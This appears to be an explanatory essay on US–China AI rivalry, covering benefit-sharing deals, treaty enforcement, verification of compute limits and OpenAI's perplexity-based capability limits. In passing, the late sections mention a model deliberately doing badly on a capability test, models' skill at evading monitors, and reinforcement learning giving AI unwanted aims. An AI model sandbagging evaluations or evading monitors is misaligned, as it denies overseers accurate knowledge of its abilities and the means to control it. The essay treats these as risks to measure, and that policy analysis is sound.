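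By June 2026 Drexel was less hopeful about a decisive lead. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) describes three ways the rivalry could shape AI's values. In "breakaway dominance", one country gets so far ahead that its values spread along with its power, as British law and language spread after the Industrial Revolution. Drexel thinks Chinese companies are following too closely for this to be likely. In the "encoded values" model, countries build their values into the systems they export. In "emergent control regimes", rivals develop shared rules over time, as the superpowers did for nuclear weapons.

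Chinese regulations require frontier AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", and Drexel expects cheap Chinese models that comply to spread through poorer countries. He thinks the United States has no comparable vision of what democratic AI should do for citizens, and that some American products, such as tools for targeted political manipulation, weaken democracy. He wants a presidential council or a congressional commission to develop a democratic alternative.

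Drexel's own example shows that a technology can lose the values its makers built into it. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, yet China turned it into a system of surveillance and censorship. Other countries could likewise retrain a freely published Chinese model to discuss Tiananmen. Values built into AI are more likely to last where users can't change the model or don't notice what it leaves out.

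Drexel's third model could also favour one side. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology. The speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, made the United States look responsible, and pushed the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors for other countries. Drexel thinks Washington could gain similarly from rules on autonomous weapons or AI-designed changes to human genes.

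### A promise to share

The two powers could also agree in advance on how the winner would treat the loser. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence. They would have to agree to this before either knew who would win. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", a philosophical term for choosing rules without knowing one's own place under them.

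Suppose China has a 20 percent chance of winning everything and otherwise gets nothing. The United States offers it a certain 20 percent instead. If value rises in proportion to a country's share, the offer and the gamble are both worth 0.20, so China has no reason to prefer either. But the first fifth of the world's resources would probably matter more to China than the last fifth, because the first fifth could keep the country safe and rich. If value rises with the square root of the share, the certain 20 percent is worth 0.45, while the gamble is still worth 0.20. The United States gains too, since a certain 80 percent is worth 0.89 to it and an 80 percent chance of everything is worth 0.80.

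With the square root, China should accept any guaranteed share above 4 percent, and the United States any above 64 percent. That leaves 32 percent of the total to bargain over. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers even more cautious countries, which value each tenfold increase in resources equally. If the winner gets 10,000 units, the loser gets 1, and the odds are even, each country should accept any guaranteed amount above 100 units. The table shows how much would be left to bargain over, as a share of the total.

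| Stronger side's chance of winning | Value rises in proportion | Value rises with the square root | Each tenfold increase counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 98% |
| 80% | 0% | 32% | 84% |
| 90% | 0% | 18% | 60% |
| 99% | 0% | 2% | 9% |

The room for a deal shrinks as the winner becomes clearer, so waiting reduces it on average. Suppose each side values a share of the outcome at its square root. If the stronger side's chance of winning might move from 80 percent to either 70 or 90, the average amount left to bargain over falls from 32 to 30 percent. Forethought finds that the weaker side has more reason to hurry, while the stronger may hold out for better terms. The weaker side can offer the stronger a larger share to settle early.

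For a deal to be possible, both governments must also roughly agree on the odds. If each thought it had an 80 percent chance of winning everything, and valued a share at the square root of its size, each would demand at least 64 percent, and the two demands would add up to more than the whole. A leader who wanted supremacy for its own sake might refuse to share at all.

The bargain is more attractive when racing endangers both sides. If racing carried a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that left nothing for anyone, China's 20 percent chance of winning would fall to 17 percent. Even a government that valued its share strictly in proportion to its size would then prefer a guaranteed 20 percent, as long as the deal also ended the race. If both countries promised to share but kept racing, losing would be less frightening, but much of the danger of catastrophe would remain.

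The governments would also have to decide what to share. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing resources, access to AI, and profits. The differences would matter greatly to a country that feared domination. China could receive a fifth of the profits from American superintelligence and still depend on Washington to keep paying, whereas its own data centres and army would give it some power to resist if the payments stopped.

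### Keeping the promise

The winner would have a strong reason to break its promises. Countries usually keep agreements partly because they fear sanctions or a bad reputation, but a country that could take everything would have little to fear from either. The loser could no longer punish it, and no court has authority over both. Beijing would have reason to trust a promise from Washington only if the United States would still face serious consequences for breaking it after winning.

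One solution is to stop either country from winning outright. Forethought suggests that the two could grow at the same pace, each ready to retaliate if the other took more than its share. This would work if both could see what the other was building, cared enough about future cooperation, and could not gain a decisive advantage in a single move. But the deal is meant to protect against a secret intelligence explosion, which would break two of these conditions by hiding what one country was building and giving it a decisive advantage in a single move.

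The countries might instead use AI to bind themselves to the agreement. Each could install systems that would damage its own economy or weapons if it broke the terms. They could also jointly build a neutral, AI-controlled force to enforce the terms against either side. If humans commanded such a force, whoever captured it could rule the world. Forethought hopes jointly designed AI could be easier to check and harder to corrupt than human commanders. Each government would still have to be sure the other had not hidden a way to switch the system off, and a fault in the neutral force could leave both countries defenseless against it.

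Rival powers could also make themselves dependent on each other. Members of the European Union merged their trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make another war unthinkable. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have proposed that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly. If neither country could run the most advanced systems without the other's chips or staff, neither could easily leave and control the technology alone. This would be safer than a promise about the future because each side would have something to withhold from the start. But the United States would have to give up its lead before it knew whether the deal worked.

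The methods that would make a promise binding would also make a bad deal hard to undo. An AI that no government could override would enforce the agreed division of the world even if it was foolish, and the leaders who signed the deal would be choosing for people not yet born. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s as a warning about trading away future wealth too early. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Many were struggling with inflation and didn't understand what the vouchers might be worth, so they sold them for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich.

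A limited deal would reduce this risk. The countries could divide only the resources they expected to use within 20 years, then negotiate again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. But, as with MacAskill's temporary joint project, whichever country was stronger when the deal expired could dictate the next one, so both might race to be the stronger one by then.

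One commenter on Forethought's proposal, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, would instead have both countries design a single superintelligence to pursue what is good, so that there would be no separate winner to break the promise. Another replies that if the two governments trusted each other enough to do that, they should agree not to build superintelligence until people broadly agreed that they knew how to make it safe. Plan A is closer to this second view. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview about Plan A, describes the plan's extra decade as time to spread AI's power widely and keep the changes reversible.

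American policy debate is still far from any of these bargains. Carnegie Endowment (2026), published in May, argues that Washington should reject even a deal to ease chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. According to the same piece, when the two governments held their first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

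## Whether limits on superintelligence could be checked

Neither the United States nor China would hold back for long without checking that the other was doing the same. A data centre that is building a superintelligence may look like any other, so inspectors would have to examine the chips, data centres, training runs and research that go into building a superintelligence.

### What inspectors would look for

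New chips are the easiest to track because few factories make them. Inspectors would have to search for the millions already sold. Large data centres show up in satellite images, but a few hundred chips fit in one room.

A training run is harder to detect. Chips use electricity and give off heat whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good results, is even harder to distinguish from serving customers, because much of its computing also goes into producing answers. Even after a model is finished, outsiders can misjudge how much computing went into training it. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026),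 this was far less than outsiders had estimated.

Research is the hardest to check, because a better training method may be only a few pages of mathematics.

### A draft treaty

The most detailed plan for such checks is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with those two countries as the first members of its governing council. The draft agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

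These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits because nobody knows how much training makes an AI dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

The draft would also ban anyone from keeping more computing power outside a monitored facility than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would take about two years to reach the banned amount, and 400 hidden chips would take about a month. In 2026 alone, Huawei is making more than 2,000 times the computing power of those 400 chips, so inspectors would probably miss some violations. But a secret run just over the limit would at first produce a model like those of 2025, and inspectors who missed it could still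 catch a project large enough to build a superintelligence.

Much of the checking could begin with methods that governments already use.

| What inspectors check | Existing tools | New tools needed |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips are | Supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, spying, power use, surprise inspections, whistleblowers | None to begin |
| What chips are doing | Inspectors with continuous physical access | Tamper-resistant monitoring built into chips |
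| What researchers are doing | Interviews, spying, whistleblowers | An agreed list of permitted training methods |

Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. Technology for monitoring a chip's use remotely is at an early stage, and an owner could defeat it by not installing the necessary software. Inspectors would still have to find the chips first.

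The draft's most unusual provisions would restrict research that makes general AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify, with exceptions for specific uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, few enough for governments to keep track of. Inspectors would also compare permitted training runs with the approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had broken the rules.

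Counting researchers works less well once AI does research. The November 2025 draft restricts training but leaves people largely free to run existing models, and it acknowledges that AI able to automate much of AI development would require more invasive controls. A year later, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code and probably speeding up its research, so inspectors might already need to know what the permitted models were working on.

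If inspectors found a violation, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go on to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means. Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. These measures might stop a small country, but if the violator were China or the United States, the other would have to decide whether to attack it, with the same risk of war as under mutual assured AI malfunction.

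Either country could also leave the treaty openly and keep its chips. Scher and colleagues considered having countries dismantle their chips and chip factories, which might take a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose access to existing AI. They admit that their plan would end the American lead and might expose secrets to inspectors, and that no government is ready to sign it. They would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, and the new US-China channel for AI incidents could be an early example.

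### How better methods weaken a limit

A fixed limit on compute becomes less strict every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table's figures are based on that rate continuing and on each H100 still performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

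| Years after the limit begins | Operations needed to match a 10²⁴ run from year 0 | Time on 16 H100s | Year-0 operations that a 10²⁴ run is now worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 80 days | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 8.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |

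After five years, a developer could get 243 times as much out of a permitted run of the same size. If the limit had begun in 2026, then just over four years later a legal run could match a Claude model trained with 10²⁶ operations. By then, a developer could also match the abilities that first required 10²⁴ operations with a run too small to need approval.

Governments could divide the limit by three each year to compensate. But by the fifth year, they would also have to limit unmonitored computing power to about a fifteenth of one H100, which is less than a good gaming computer has. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

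Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, a gain that would ordinarily take about two years. An entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips.

This is why MIRI wants to restrict research. If the restrictions slowed improvement to 1.2-fold a year (an invented figure), a permitted run after five years would match one using only 2.5 times as much compute today, instead of 243 times. The limit on compute therefore stays effective only if the limits on research work, and those are the hardest to verify. Without limits on research, a treaty could still give governments several useful years, but probably not the decades MIRI wants.

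### Limiting ability instead of compute

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested limiting how good a model is, instead of how much compute goes into it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives each correct next word a one in two chance has a perplexity of 2, and a model that gives it a one in four chance has a perplexity of 4.

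OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68.

The scores have recently improved much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that they fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and about five months at the later one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the scores may explain the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI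 tested its models on a small amount of data.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned the idea into a proposal on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. But OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

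Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute as a basis for limits. If researchers find a more efficient way to train a model, the improvement appears in the model's perplexity score, so better methods don't erode the limit as they would a limit on compute.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic as its chief science officer. He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's, but argued that perplexity misses too much because it measures only pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses (the logarithm of perplexity), yet score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad ability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores only 137. A limit on loss alone could therefore have stopped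 GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the score got worse while the model stayed just as able. Companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give AI aims its makers don't want. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents.

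*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model trained never to use the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to every word containing a Z. Auditors would notice this, but to catch subtler tricks they would have to read the company's training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

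Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit stopped them from using them in larger models. If the limit ended, or a spy stole the discoveries, AI could improve very suddenly. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable outsider judges compliance, because it would gain some time and governments could improve the rules later.

Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitors and how much AI speeds up AI research. Testing the finished model comes closer to measuring the danger, but a developer would have to build a dangerous model before anyone could test it. The model might also deliberately do badly on the test. Compute limits apply before training starts, and loss helps developers predict how strong a model will be before reinforcement learning begins. A sensible agreement would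 probably use all these measures, since each can cover something the others don't.

Rival countries would find limits on superintelligence hard to check because inspectors need access. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company's outside evaluators will monitor figures such as how it divides its compute. When METR assessed Anthropic, it could tell readers whether its conclusions depended on evidence the company had removed. Beijing would probably not accept an American inspector's report if Washington could remove evidence from it, and neither government would want the other's inspectors to read its best training code. Limits on ability are therefore more promising among companies in one country, while rival governments would probably have to start with chips.

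### What nuclear weapons can teach

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the industry, beginning with uranium mines, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, which alone had the bomb, would give up its weapons once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan had failed by the end of the year, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

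China might object to an AI treaty for similar reasons. If it had to open its data centres before the United States gave anything up, American inspectors could learn its secrets while American companies kept their lead. MIRI's draft would apply the same limits to both countries, which is fairer to China but would require more of the United States. It also lets governments check compliance themselves, so neither would have to trust an international authority like the one Baruch proposed.

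Limits on nuclear tests were more successful. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from far away. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on the number of inspections: Moscow had offered two or three a year, and Washington wanted at least seven.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but for years they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, citing seismic estimates that scientists disputed. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The treaty came into force two years later.

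This history suggests that enemy governments can limit what they are able to measure and work together on measuring the rest. But training runs don't produce the seismic waves that make large nuclear tests detectable from thousands of kilometres away. A limit on compute also weakens as researchers learn to do more with the same amount, whereas the 150-kiloton limit stayed equally strict however much physicists learned. And a little secret cheating might decide the contest over AI, as Aschenbrenner fears, while one secret nuclear test could not have decided the nuclear arms race.

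### Verification research in 2026

The United States started Project Vela, a research programme on detecting nuclear tests, several years before the 1963 treaty. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for similar ambition now. Amodo, which makes verification hardware and would gain from more spending, wants developers to be able to prove specific claims without revealing their models or data. For example, a company might prove that its chips ran only an approved model, or that a training run used agreed code.

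One method is recomputation. Devices called network taps copy the data passing between a data centre's chips and the outside world, and inspectors later repeat some of the work on chips they trust. If the results don't match, the company may have been doing something other than what it reported. If 1 percent of the jobs broke the rules, inspectors who repeated 500 jobs chosen at random would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one violation. But they would have to know that the data centre existed and that the taps had recorded everything.

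Amodo is building a pilot of this system on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has equipped racks of H100s so that a government-funded team can try to defeat the monitoring. The team controls the tests and publishes failures as well as successes, so its results are more useful than a company's demonstration. Both projects are tiny compared with a site like SpaceX's Colossus 2.

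Much of the larger government effort is still only proposed. After the employees' letter of July 2026, the think tank IFP recommended that the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation set up programmes on AI verification. It also wants CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to receive at least $84 million a year for all its work and to lead a verification consortium with industry. The consortium would provide hardware for tests and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. IFP expects philanthropists to fund its proposed prize competitions.

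IFP proposes that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without other governments' cooperation. It also proposes using the new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures that both countries could accept. A joint trial in one American and one Chinese data centre would be the closest equivalent to the 1988 experiment, and neither government would have to agree to a limit first.
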